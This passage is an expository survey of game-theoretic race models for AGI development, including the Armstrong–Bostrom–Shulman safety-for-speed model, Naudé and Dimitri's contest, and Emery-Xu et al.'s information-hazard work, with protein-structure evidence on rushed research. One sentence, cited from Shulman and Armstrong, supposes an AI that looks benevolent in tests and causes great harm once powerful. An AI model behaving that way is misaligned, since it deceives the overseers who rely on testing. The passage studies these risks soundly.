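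The same formula applies to a tournament in which the winner earns more for a better innovation. Suppose each research draw produces an innovation whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A firm that makes z of the Z draws wins with probability z/Z, and the best of the Z draws is worth Z/(Z + 1) on average. The firm's expected winnings are therefore z/(Z + 1), which is the patent-race formula with V = 1 and r = 1. A rival's extra research lowers the firm's chance of winning in both games, but it also raises the expected value of the prize in the tournament and brings the prize sooner in the race.

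The result holds only for some timings of payment. When firms pay until somebody wins, as in Lee and Wilde's version, each firm works harder as rivals join, whereas in a Tullock contest with two or more identical players, each works less hard. A race in which firms watch and respond to each other's progress needs yet another model.

The equivalence also covers only the players and leaves out the further benefit to society, which Guerra (2019) counts separately. Two companies lobbying for a licence may face the same incentives as two companies looking for a medicine, but only the research produces a medicine that the public can use.

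### What people spend in the laboratory

Experimenters often test Tullock's model by giving people money they can spend on chances of winning a prize. Roman Sheremeta's 2013 review of contest experiments found that participants usually spent more than the equilibrium amount. He discussed several possible reasons, including mistakes and the pleasure of winning.

Experiments on research tournaments have given a different result. In *Acquisition Reform* (Fullerton, Linster and colleagues, 1999), 103 students at the University of New Mexico played versions of Taylor's game. They paid for random numbers between 0 and 999, and the highest number in each group won the prize. The researchers varied the group size, the prize and the number of draws allowed. Most students followed a stopping rule, though not always the theoretically optimal one. In four of the five versions, students made slightly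 fewer draws than Taylor's model predicts.

The exception was a long tournament with many competitors. Fullerton and colleagues attribute the excess there to differences between students, some of whom stopped too early and others too late. In a tournament with only two periods, the keenest students soon reached the limit on draws, so they couldn't make up for those who did little. In a longer tournament, they had time to more than make up the difference. The researchers warn that real firms in long, crowded tournaments could lose money in the same way.

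The limit on draws may explain why these students did not overspend as much as participants in Tullock experiments. AI companies have no such limit, but they have far more money at stake and more time to learn from their mistakes. If they overspend too, equilibrium models will understate how hard they race.

### An all-pay contest for AGI

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, a discussion paper that later appeared in a journal in 2020, use a contest model to ask how governments could reduce the danger of an AGI race. They call it an all-pay contest because every team pays for its research. It is not an all-pay auction, since the team that spends most can still lose. With two teams, i and j, team i builds the first AGI with probability

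pᵢ = aᵢxᵢ/(bᵢ + xᵢ + xⱼ).

Here x is a team's investment, a is the highest chance of success that its technology allows, and b reflects how hard the problem is. This is Tullock's formula with m = 1, adjusted so that both teams may fail. The prize is worth 1, and each unit of investment costs c.

Naudé and Dimitri assume that each team tries to maximise its chance of winning, provided it expects at least to break even. It therefore invests until its expected profit is zero. They define a "competition coefficient" for each team, a/c − b, which is the most it could invest without expecting a loss if it had no rival. In equilibrium, the team with the highest coefficient invests that amount and everyone else stays out. If several teams tie for the highest coefficient, they can divide the same total among themselves in any way.

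For example, let both teams have b = 2 and c = 0.025, and let a be 0.4 for the stronger team and 0.3 for the weaker one. Their coefficients are 14 and 10. The stronger team invests 14 and has a 35 percent chance of success. The weaker team cannot break even against that much investment, so it invests nothing.

The result depends heavily on what the teams want. If the stronger team maximises profit instead, it invests only 3 and the weaker team invests 7, so both compete. Naudé and Dimitri prove that this can happen, although one passage of their paper states the effect the wrong way round. If both teams maximise profit, they invest about 4.0 and 2.5. A weak team stays out in the original version because its rival is willing to spend its entire expected profit to improve its chance of winning.

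Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of serious competitors, which they put at about half a dozen in 2018, will probably stay small. Their model gives little support for that number, because when teams maximise their chance of winning, it predicts only one competitor unless several have exactly equal coefficients. They also think a small field is good for safety, but they take this from the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, as teams in their own model make no choices about safety.

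Naudé and Dimitri then add an intermediate prize, for an advanced AI that falls short of AGI. This prize makes research more rewarding, because a team can earn it only through its own research and both teams may earn it. If it is worth 0.25 and the stronger team's highest chance of earning it is 0.4, that team's investment rises from 14 to 18. By contrast, a second prize reduces effort in an ordinary Tullock contest between two players with m = 1. If the winner gets 100, giving the loser 40 reduces the prize spread to 60 and each player's effort from 25 to 15.

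They accept that this also makes AGI more likely, although their formula exaggerates the increase by counting the value of the intermediate prize as part of the chance of AGI. In the example, the correct chance rises only from 35 to 36 percent. They still recommend such prizes, arguing that more investment will mean better research and perhaps fewer teams. The model does not show that better-funded research is safer, and an intermediate prize open to everyone also raises the weaker teams' coefficients.

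Their tax proposal works in the opposite direction. The government would tax the winner's prize at a higher rate the less friendly the AGI is to human interests. A 50 percent tax reduces the stronger team's investment from 14 to 6, but its chance of success falls only from 35 to 30 percent, because the last units of investment added little. A rate of 87.5 percent or more would stop it from investing at all. In the model, any tax on the prize would have these effects. The tax would encourage safer designs only if teams could choose how safe to make their AGI and the government could measure that safety. The tax would also be due only after somebody had built AGI, when a disaster may already have happened.

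Naudé and Dimitri's last main proposal is public procurement, in which governments would pay for AGI research and require safety features in return. They argue that this would let governments coordinate the search and avoid excessive competition, and they acknowledge that it would amount to nationalising AGI. Their model has no public buyer, so the case for procurement rests on arguments outside it. A government that used procurement would be in the position of Taylor's sponsor, who can decide how many teams compete. The government would lose much of that control if developers could still race for a larger prize in the private market.

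## The first AGI race model: trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models how much safety rival teams would give up to build AGI first. The teams choose how careful to be, and money plays no part, whereas teams in Naudé and Dimitri's later model choose only how much to spend.

### Capability, safety and score

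Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AGI. The winner's AGI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.2 and team B has 0.9. If both are completely safe, A wins by 0.2 to −0.1, with no risk of disaster. If B cuts its safety to 0.6, its score rises to 0.3 and it wins, but with a 40 percent chance of disaster.

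The number μ reflects how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. A team that abandons safety altogether adds 1 to its score. If μ is 10, differences in capability are usually much larger than 1. If μ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally capable, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the race, and in equilibrium they take almost no precautions.

A safe AGI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival builds a safe AGI, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, or how much worse this outcome is for it than building a safe AGI itself. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out higher values, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

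Enmity determines the prize spread. If every team chooses the same s, winning is worth s on average and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the spread is es. Without enmity the spread is zero, and teams have no reason to give up safety for speed.

Only the winner's safety affects the chance of disaster, although some later models also count the carelessness of losers.

### When no team knows its own capability

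Armstrong and colleagues first consider the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They think this is close to the real situation in AI research, since developers know their resources but not how hard the problem is or which approach will solve it. All the teams are in the same position, so in a symmetric equilibrium they all choose the same s.

To find it, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε while the others stay at s. The cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost to its best rival by less than ε. Whatever that rival's capability, the team's own is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, so the chance that it falls in this narrow gap is ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth es. The expected gain from the cut is therefore

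εes/μ.

The cut also has a cost. The team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, it now has an extra probability ε of causing a disaster and losing a prize worth 1. The expected cost is

ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so es/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en).

When μ is less than en, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). When μ is at least en, no team gains by cutting safety, even if every team is completely safe, so all teams choose s = 1 and the risk is zero. The risk can be zero only because the model assumes that complete safety is possible.

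When e = 1 and μ = 1.5, and two teams start at full safety, a team that cuts safety slightly gains 0.67 per unit cut and loses 0.50, so both teams cut. Winning is worth less as they become less safe, and they stop when s reaches 0.75, where the gain has fallen to 0.50 and the risk of disaster is 25 percent. With five teams, the loss is only 0.20 per unit, so they keep cutting until s is 0.30 and the risk is 70 percent.

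Extra rivals reduce the expected harm from a small cut in safety, because a team's carelessness matters only if it wins, and a team with many rivals will probably lose. The gain from the cut is es/μ per unit, however many rivals there are.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach this point step by step, each reducing its safety a little in response to the others. Their model doesn't include this process, since each team chooses its level of safety once.

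### When teams know their own capability

In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Balancing the gain from a small cut against its cost, for a team with capability x, gives

e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′),

where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is

s = x/(en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams are less safe. They seldom win, so they have little to lose by taking risks, whereas a strong team puts a likely victory in danger.

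When e = 1, the formula becomes s = x/n. With two teams and μ = 1.5, the strongest possible team chooses a safety of 0.75, the same as every team chose when none had any information. Any weaker team chooses less. The more capable team always wins, and its capability is 1 on average, so its safety averages 0.50 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent.

With five teams, the winner's average capability rises to 1.25. But each team's safety is now only a fifth of its capability, so the winner's safety averages 0.25 and the risk is 75 percent.

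### When every team knows every capability

In the public-information case, the outcome depends on Δ, the gap in capability between the best team and the second best. The best team wins and chooses

s = Δ/e,

again up to a maximum of 1. It can't be any safer because the second team would then overtake it. To win, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, and that would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It is indifferent between the two when s = Δ/e.

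If two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.9 and a 70 percent risk of disaster. The second team could match that score only by taking no precautions. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) showed in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the second team chooses a safety of (1 − e)Δ/e, which is zero in this example. The original report doesn't give this result. Because the second team loses, its lack of precautions can't cause a disaster in this model, but it keeps the leader from being more careful.

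When μ is 1.5, the average gap is 0.50 between two teams and 0.25 between the best two of five. If safety always equalled the gap, the risks would be 50 and 75 percent. The model's actual risks are slightly higher because safety can't exceed 1, which is complete safety, even when the leader's gap does.

The table gives the risk of disaster at μ = 1.5, including what happens when enmity is halved.

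| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that more information can make the race more dangerous. They call this an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from spreading true information. In the table, most of the added risk comes from teams learning their own capability. Learning about rivals adds at most two percentage points to the risk when enmity is 1 and reduces it when enmity is 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues note this exception, which occurs when both enmity and μ are low. Emery and colleagues later found that the comparison between private and public information also depends on how decisive the race is.

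### More teams, less enmity

Adding teams can make the race safer when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team can win only if all its rivals are weak too, which is less likely with more rivals. With e = 1, a race with five teams is safer than one with two when μ exceeds about 7.3. At μ = 10, the risk is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

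This exception is of limited practical use because the risk is already low where it applies. It also disappears if the teams know each other's capabilities. In that case, the risk at μ = 10 is about 10 percent with two teams and 22 percent with five, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues therefore see little use in splitting teams up, which would help only if the new teams somehow forgot each other's capabilities.

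They generally recommend the opposite, encouraging teams to merge. They also suggest directing research towards approaches where cutting corners brings little advantage, and reducing enmity by sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. Their advice on secrecy depends on the circumstances, and they warn that secrecy can undermine the trust needed for an agreement.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines whether developers could reduce enmity by promising to donate part of any enormous profits they make from AI. Suppose the winner must give half its prize to causes that all the teams value as much as their own profits. Losing the race is then half as bad for a team, so an enmity of 1 has the same effect as an enmity of 0.5. In the public-information case, the risk with two teams falls from 52 to 30 percent. But the promise has to be credible, and a company that had just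 built AGI might be powerful enough to obstruct a court that tried to enforce it.

### An auction in which only the winner pays

Armstrong and colleagues' model has a close parallel in auction theory, though they do not present it as a contest or an auction. If the model is read as an auction, a team's bid is the safety it gives up, 1 − s, and its capability is a head start. The team with the highest total of the two wins.

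Emery and colleagues make part of this connection. They show that the model is a contest with Hirshleifer's difference formula and infinite decisiveness, and they compare it to an all-pay auction. The comparison fits the rule for winning but not the payments. Losers pay in an all-pay auction, as they do in Loury's patent race, but a team that gives up safety and loses the AGI race is no worse off for having done so.

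A closer match is an ordinary sealed-bid auction, in which the highest bidder pays its own bid and the others pay nothing. Suppose each of n bidders values the object at a random amount between 0 and μ and knows only its own value. In equilibrium, each bids low enough to keep 1/n of its value as profit if it wins. Replacing value with capability and profit with safety gives s = x/n, the private-information rule for e = 1.

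If the bidders know each other's values, the one with the highest value only has to match the second highest. Its profit is the difference between the two values, just as the leader's safety was Δ in the public-information case. Average profit is the same in both auctions, μ/(n + 1), which explains why the private and public risks in the table are almost equal when e = 1. The upper limit on safety causes the small remaining difference.

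An auction winner's payment goes to the seller, but when an AGI developer gives up safety, nobody receives what it gave up, and every team shares the resulting risk. This is a new form of rent dissipation, in which the prize loses value through the chance of disaster rather than through wasted effort. With two teams and no information, it loses a quarter of its expected value at e = 1.

The teams also get nothing in return for the added risk. In all three information cases the most capable team wins, as it would if every team were completely safe. When no team knows its own capability, each of two teams can expect a payoff of 0.375, compared with 0.50 if both were safe. A patent race at least brings the invention sooner, but the payoffs in this model don't depend on when AGI arrives, so the model leaves out any benefit from having it earlier. It also leaves out any harm to people outside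 the competing teams.

### Borrowing or rediscovery?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman may not have known the older race theories. Their 2013 report cites seven works, none of them about patent races, contests or arms races. Six are about advanced AI, and the seventh is Bostrom's paper on information hazards.

*A model of AI development*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, announced the report and asked readers, "What is the most similar work that you know of?" Its author expected that somebody had built models like this for nuclear security, but didn't know of any. None of the replies mentioned patent races, but one reader suggested a model of bank runs as a distant analogy. In that model, depositors either all leave their money in the bank or all rush to withdraw it, which makes it more like a stag hunt than a race for a prize.

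The database PhilArchive lists nine references for the journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), including Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*. If the journal version kept all seven earlier references, these two are the only additions. Hardin's essay is about people who ruin a shared resource because each gains by using more of it, which is relevant to a shared disaster but is not a theory of racing.

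The idea of an arms race has a clearer origin. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) discussed how advanced AI differs from nuclear weapons and responded to a debate about whether competition between countries would defeat any attempt to regulate AI. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that researchers could use the theory and history of nuclear weapons to study an AI arms race. They thought much of the danger from AI would come from developing it, whereas the danger from nuclear weapons came mainly from their use.

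Shulman and Armstrong also announced a game-theoretic model in which the risk of disaster depended on the number of competitors, the amount of chance in development times, the exchange rate between risk and speed, and how strongly each competitor preferred to be the first to develop safe AI. The 2013 model has close counterparts to all four. The number of competitors is n, the preference for being first is e, and μ combines the other two by comparing the random spread in capability with what a team gains by cutting corners. The 2011 paper has a longer reference list, but it also includes no formal work on patent races, contests or arms races.

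The evidence suggests that the authors took the idea of an arms race from nuclear history and worked out the mathematics themselves. They used standard tools such as Nash equilibrium, and in the private-information case they derived a result already known in auction theory. Work missing from their reference list may also have influenced them, but a patent-race model would have been an awkward source because the losers in such a model have to pay for their research.

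### Does reputation also reward safety?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) wrote in the abstract of the journal version that their results would have practical value if they "persist in more realistic models". One commenter on the LessWrong post had already objected that the model was unrealistic because it left out reputation. The commenter argued that skimping on safety saves money, but a company known for accidents and security failures loses customers, and that carmakers fit air bags partly because buyers want them. The commenter also complained that modellers can get the result they want by including reasons to compete and leaving out reasons to cooperate.

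The model does contain one selfish reason for safety, since the winner loses its whole prize in a disaster. It has no reward for safety from customers, but adding one is simple. Suppose a team that goes from no safety to complete safety earns an extra r, whether or not it wins the race, where r is a fraction of the value of AGI. When no team knows its capability, a small cut now costs 1/n + r per unit, so

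s = μ(1/n + r)/e,

up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and μ = 1.5, two teams become completely safe if r is at least 0.17, but five teams need an r of 0.47. Customers would have to make safety worth almost half as much to each developer as AGI itself. That is conceivable if AGI is one product among many, but much less so if it brings its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

Other commenters replied that a company can protect its reputation without being safe, for example by threatening critics or hiding accidents. One recalled that the Soviet authorities tried to cover up the Chernobyl disaster while people were being exposed to radiation.

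A stronger reply in Shulman and Armstrong's 2011 paper is that the benefits of being first go mainly to one developer, while an accidental disaster threatens all of humanity. Even a developer that cares about its customers therefore has too little reason to protect everyone else. Reputation also works best when buyers can learn from failures and take their business elsewhere, but a disaster on that scale would leave no buyers. Customers might not be able to identify the safer developer beforehand either because, as Shulman and Armstrong warn, an AI might appear benevolent in tests and cause great harm only once it became more powerful.

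The objection is more persuasive for smaller failures, which customers can see and punish while the race is still going on. If the precautions that prevent those failures also make a disaster less likely, the model overstates the danger. Even then, reputation may not be enough without regulation. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield compared AI with several other industries in 2019 and found legal and economic incentives for firms to cut corners on safety. They doubted that existing competition law would prevent this.

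## Speed against quality when rivals' progress is hidden

Before Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams that trade safety for speed, economists had modelled races in which haste lowers the quality of the result. They call these preemption games, because each player can act early to stop its rival from acting first. A firm that files for a patent today protects a cruder invention than it would next year, but if it waits, its rival may file first.

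### Stopping early for fear of a rival

A preemption game can end immediately when the players see every move. In the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, two players alternate turns. Each turn, a player either takes the money in her own account and ends the game, or pays a dollar into the other's account, to which a referee adds another dollar. Both could do well by waiting, but in equilibrium the first player stops at once because each expects the other to stop at the next opportunity.

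In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) modeled a race between two firms that can't see each other's progress. Each firm pays a running cost to do research, and improvements that arrive at random make its innovation more valuable. Either firm can end the race at any time by filing for a patent, and the other then gets less than it would have by filing first. Until then, the only thing a firm knows about its rival is that the rival hasn't filed.

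Hopenhayn and Squintani found equilibria in which a firm files for a patent once the value of its innovation passes a threshold, and this threshold falls over time. A rival that has been silent for a long time is still a threat, because it has had longer to improve its innovation and may be about to file. A firm may file in the third year with an innovation it would have kept improving in the first.

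The race ends sooner on average when progress is public than when it is hidden. A firm that sees its rival close to filing will file first, with a less valuable innovation. The rival expects this and files even earlier. Secrecy weakens this reaction because neither firm knows how close the other is. Even so, when each firm's innovation affects only its own payoff, rivals that hide their progress stop earlier than two firms that pool their information and share the profits.

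In the model, stronger patents can also lead firms to file later. They make an innovation more valuable today, but they also increase the value of waiting for improvements. The second effect is larger when research is costly enough compared with developing innovations.

A firm may not even know whether it has a rival. *Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) models players who enter at secret times and reveal themselves only when they act. In this model, private information tends to reduce rent dissipation.

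### How long to let an idea mature

Scientists face a similar choice when they race to publish. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models researchers who have breakthroughs in private and then decide how long to develop them. Waiting improves the work, but another researcher may publish first and take the credit. With two similar researchers, the race has a unique equilibrium.

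An example shows how much the fear of losing can reduce quality. Suppose that a project reaches a quality of 1 − e^(−T) after T years of work, where 1 is perfect, and that the interest rate is 0.1. Let K be the interest rate plus the yearly risk that a rival publishes first. A scientist should stop when the yearly growth rate of quality falls to K, which happens at a quality of 1/(1 + K).

Without a rival, K is 0.1, so she works for 2.4 years and reaches a quality of 0.91. Now suppose a rival had the same idea up to a year before or after she did, and only the first to publish gets credit. In equilibrium, the risk of losing the race at the moment she publishes is 1 per year, which raises K to 1.1. Both scientists then stop after about eight months, at a quality of 0.48. As in the patent race where firms pay until someone wins, a rival has the same effect as a higher interest rate.

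Bobtcheff and colleagues found that making researchers better at discovering ideas and making them better at developing ideas have contrasting effects on quality. In the example, quality falls to 0.32 if faster discovery means that the two scientists start within six months of each other, but rises to 0.65 if they instead develop their ideas twice as fast.

### Evidence from structural biology

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, added a decision about which projects to start. Scientists in their model invest more in a project with high potential, one that would bring a lot of credit if done well. Potential affects how long they should work only by attracting rivals, because it raises the value of publishing now and of publishing later in the same proportion. The model therefore predicts that scientists will rush the most important projects and do them worst.

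Testing this requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on how interesting the result is. Hill and Stein found one in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at them, and adjust a model of the protein until it fits the data. They deposit the model in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where the same software scores every model. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores: the sharpness of the X-ray data, the model's fit to data not used to build it, and the share of implausible angles in the protein's backbone.

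The main sample contains 20,434 proteins whose structures nobody had deposited before. To estimate a protein's potential, Hill and Stein predicted how often a paper on its structure would be cited, using only facts available beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. Their predictions explained about 18 percent of the variation in citations. They counted a project as a race if a second team had deposited a nearly identical structure before the archive released the first. The losing team's deposit still becomes public, because the archive releases every deposit within a year by default.

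Hill and Stein then compared projects near the top of the range of potential, at the 90th percentile, with projects near the bottom, at the 10th. Leaving out publicly funded teams with less interest in winning, high-potential projects differed in three ways:

| Outcome | Difference for high-potential projects |
|---|---|
| Chance of a race | Up 3.8 percentage points, from about 6 percent |
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | About two and a half months shorter, or 11 percent |
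| Quality | 0.7 standard deviations lower |

Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, because careless scientists might prefer important projects. The difference in quality shrank to about half a standard deviation but remained statistically significant, while the difference in speed was no longer significant. Their measure of time also excludes crystal growth, which can be the slowest stage, so the evidence on quality is stronger than the evidence on speed.

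A more serious possibility is that important proteins are harder to model. Hill and Stein first controlled for size, since large proteins are usually more difficult. Adding size raised the share of the variation in quality that they could explain from 7 to 21 percent, but reduced the estimated effect of potential by only about a tenth. Size therefore explains little of the difference in quality between important and unimportant projects.

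They also used the publicly funded structural-genomics groups as a comparison. These groups aim to map many kinds of protein and care less about publishing first. They published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists. If quality fell with potential only because important proteins are harder, it should fall as steeply for these groups as for other scientists. It fell less steeply, and the groups also took slightly longer over their more important proteins.

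The two groups differ in other ways. Structural-genomics teams chose smaller and less studied proteins, and they deposited their results about a year sooner on average, partly because they seldom had a paper to write. Hill and Stein therefore added a survey experiment that randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Scientists from several fields said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks when there was more competition. A survey can't show how they would behave in their own laboratories, but varying competition at random removes the problem that important projects may also be difficult.

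The findings contrast with those of Cockburn and Henderson, who saw little sign of racing in drug companies' research spending. One reason may be that only one team can be first to publish a given structure, whereas many companies can sell similar drugs. Even so, Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams beaten to publication received only 21 percent fewer citations. In the example above, if the loser keeps 79 percent of the credit, quality falls only from 0.91 to 0.82.

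### From poor quality to danger

These results support one assumption of AGI race models, that skilled people will accept worse work to finish first. They are weak evidence of how much safety an AI developer would give up. Hill and Stein measured the precision of ordinary results, but a disaster may be a rare event that no routine score predicts. A scientist who publishes a poor structure mainly harms its users, whereas an AGI developer who causes a disaster may lose everything along with its rivals. The developer therefore has more reason to be cautious, although the larger prize also gives it more reason to rush.

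Poor protein structures can also be repaired. Hill and Stein found that later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by depositing better versions. The main cost was repeating the experiments, which Hill and Stein estimated at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. It would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. A disaster that harms everyone may leave no later team to correct the mistake.

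### Luck in a technology race

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), the published version of their 2022 paper on information hazards, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager returned to the choice between speed and safety. They kept most of the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman but made the racers two states and added luck. A state's score is still its capability minus its safety, but its chance of winning now depends on its lead in score through Hirshleifer's difference formula, where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57 percent chance of winning when m is 1 and a 95 percent chance when m is 10. When m is infinite, any lead guarantees victory, as in the 2013 model. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that, under public information, the states' choices and payoffs also approach those of the 2013 model as m grows.

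To see why decisiveness matters, suppose two states know that they are equally capable, and each has an enmity of 1, so that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Both choose a safety level of s. If one cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning is worth s. The expected gain is mεs/4. The expected cost is ε/2, because the state would have won half the time anyway and has now made its own technology more dangerous. The two are equal when

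s = 2/m,

up to a maximum of 1. At m = 2 or below, both states are completely safe. At m = 5 the risk of disaster is 60 percent, and at m = 10 it is 80 percent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody knew how much extra effort would help, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the path to a bomb was clearer, and the United States was spending heavily and taking more risks. The example fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, so greater decisiveness wasn't the only reason to hurry.

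### Close rivals and distant rivals

The article compares the same three cases as the 2013 model: neither state knows either capability, each knows only its own, or each knows both. The cases cover knowledge of capabilities, but not of whether rivals have stopped or what they intend.

Revealing capabilities can lower the risk when the gap between rivals is large and raise it when the gap is small. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 1.5, enmity is 1 and decisiveness is infinite. A state that knows only its own capability chooses a safety of half that capability. If the two states have capabilities of 1.25 and 0.25, the stronger one wins with a safety of 0.625, so the risk is 37.5 percent. Once both learn that the gap is 1, the leader can choose complete safety without falling behind, and the risk disappears. But if both have a capability of 0.75, learning this raises the risk from 62.5 to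 100 percent, because each now knows that the smallest cut in safety could win the race.

Luck moderates both effects. The table gives the risk of disaster when states know both capabilities and enmity is 1.

| Gap in capability | m = 5 | m = 10 | Infinite m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 58% | 50% |
| 1 | 17% | 18% | 0% |

When luck also affects who wins, close rivals have less reason to cut safety because a small lead no longer decides the race. But a wide gap becomes more dangerous because the laggard sometimes wins. When the gap is 1 and m is 10, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.90. The laggard chooses only 0.11 and wins about one time in nine.

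Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate how a state's false belief that it is behind can drive a race. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. Instead, American planners believed they were behind and built faster. In 1961 they learned that the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union only 4. The example fits the model only loosely, because the danger came more from the size of the arsenals than from unsafe development.

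### When is public information safer?

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is more dangerous than private information only when a race is highly decisive. In their main simulation, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information appears safer when decisiveness, m, is below 6. Their explanation is that close rivals who know each other's capabilities respond strongly to luck, and so become safer more quickly as m falls. They also find that a race in which no state knows any capability is always at least as safe as one in which each knows its own.

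The ranking of public and private information depends on the article's formula for private information, which fails a simple check. If all states have the same capability, a state learns nothing new from seeing its own, so the level of safety should be the same in all three cases. With an enmity of 1, the article's formula for no information gives 2/m, which matches the calculation for equal rivals above, but its formula for private information gives 1.39/m. The private-information formula treats a lead in capability as an equal lead in score, but stronger states use part of their lead to be safer, so their lead in score is smaller.

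The error affects the comparison. Solving the game numerically with the values from the article's simulation gives a risk at m = 5 of about 31 percent with private information and 39 percent with public information. Public information is therefore still more dangerous at m = 5, although the article reports the opposite. The next table gives the same comparison for capabilities between 0 and 1.5 and an enmity of 1, with approximate figures for m = 5.

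| Decisiveness | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 5 | 8% | 34% | 44% |
| Infinite m | 25% | 50% | 52% |

Luck makes the race safer in all three cases, but in this example it widens the gap between private and public information. Similarly, secrecy reduces the pressure to hurry in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model. There is still a case for openness between less hostile states, because learning about rivals reduced the risk in the 2013 model when enmity was low.

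Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend openness early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and more secrecy later. The corrected figures weaken the case for early openness between bitter rivals, although the choice matters little if luck is so important that both states are almost completely safe either way. Their warning about hype does not depend on the faulty formula. If states wrongly believe that a little more speed will decide the race, they will take risks for a smaller gain than they expect.

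The model also takes each state's information as given. Real states can hide their progress, exaggerate it or spy on one another, and the article leaves those choices to later work. The model assumes that both states know how decisive the race is. A state that thinks its rival considers the race decisive might cut corners even if it disagrees, because it expects the rival to cut them.

### When the loser can also cause a disaster

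Only the winner's safety matters in the 2013 model, but a losing developer may also test dangerous systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average:

overall safety = γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety.

The weight γ lies between 0.5 and 1. At 1, only the winner matters, and at 0.5, both matter equally.

Suppose again that no state knows any capability, decisiveness is infinite, capabilities range from 0 to 1.5 and enmity is 1. When only the winner's safety affects the risk, each state chooses a safety of 0.75 and the risk is 25 percent. When both states' safety matters equally, each chooses 0.375 and the risk rises to 62.5 percent. Cutting safety gains a state as much speed as before, but if it wins, its own carelessness now accounts for only half of the danger. If it loses, it doesn't care whether a disaster happens, because an enmity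 of 1 makes the rival's success equally bad. Economists call this kind of safety a public good, and each state leaves too much of it to others because everyone benefits from it.

Less hostile states have more reason to remain careful after losing. In the same example with an enmity of 0.5, both states choose complete safety even when their choices matter equally.

The weighted average reflects this change in incentives but doesn't add a second source of danger. If both states keep their safety at 0.75, the formula gives the same 25 percent risk whatever the value of γ. If two systems each had an independent 25 percent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be about 44 percent. The model may therefore understate the danger when the loser continues with its own system after the race.

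## Leaders and laggards: who speeds up and who cuts corners

The teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model and the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model choose their level of safety only once. In a race that lasts for years, a developer that sees a rival pull ahead can respond by working harder, giving up, or taking more risks to catch up. Economists studied the first two responses in the 1980s, using models of patent races in which firms can be ahead or behind.

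### When a small lead ends the race

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Drew Fudenberg and his co-authors found that even the smallest lead can be enough to make a rival give up. Suppose a race would make money for one firm but lose money for two, and one firm starts a day early. A firm's chance of discovery rises with its experience, so if both firms continue, each eventually reaches a point where staying in is worthwhile even against an active rival. The early firm reaches that point a day sooner, and from then on it won't quit. The late firm would then lose money by staying, so it would have to leave. Because it can foresee this, it leaves at the start to save the expense.

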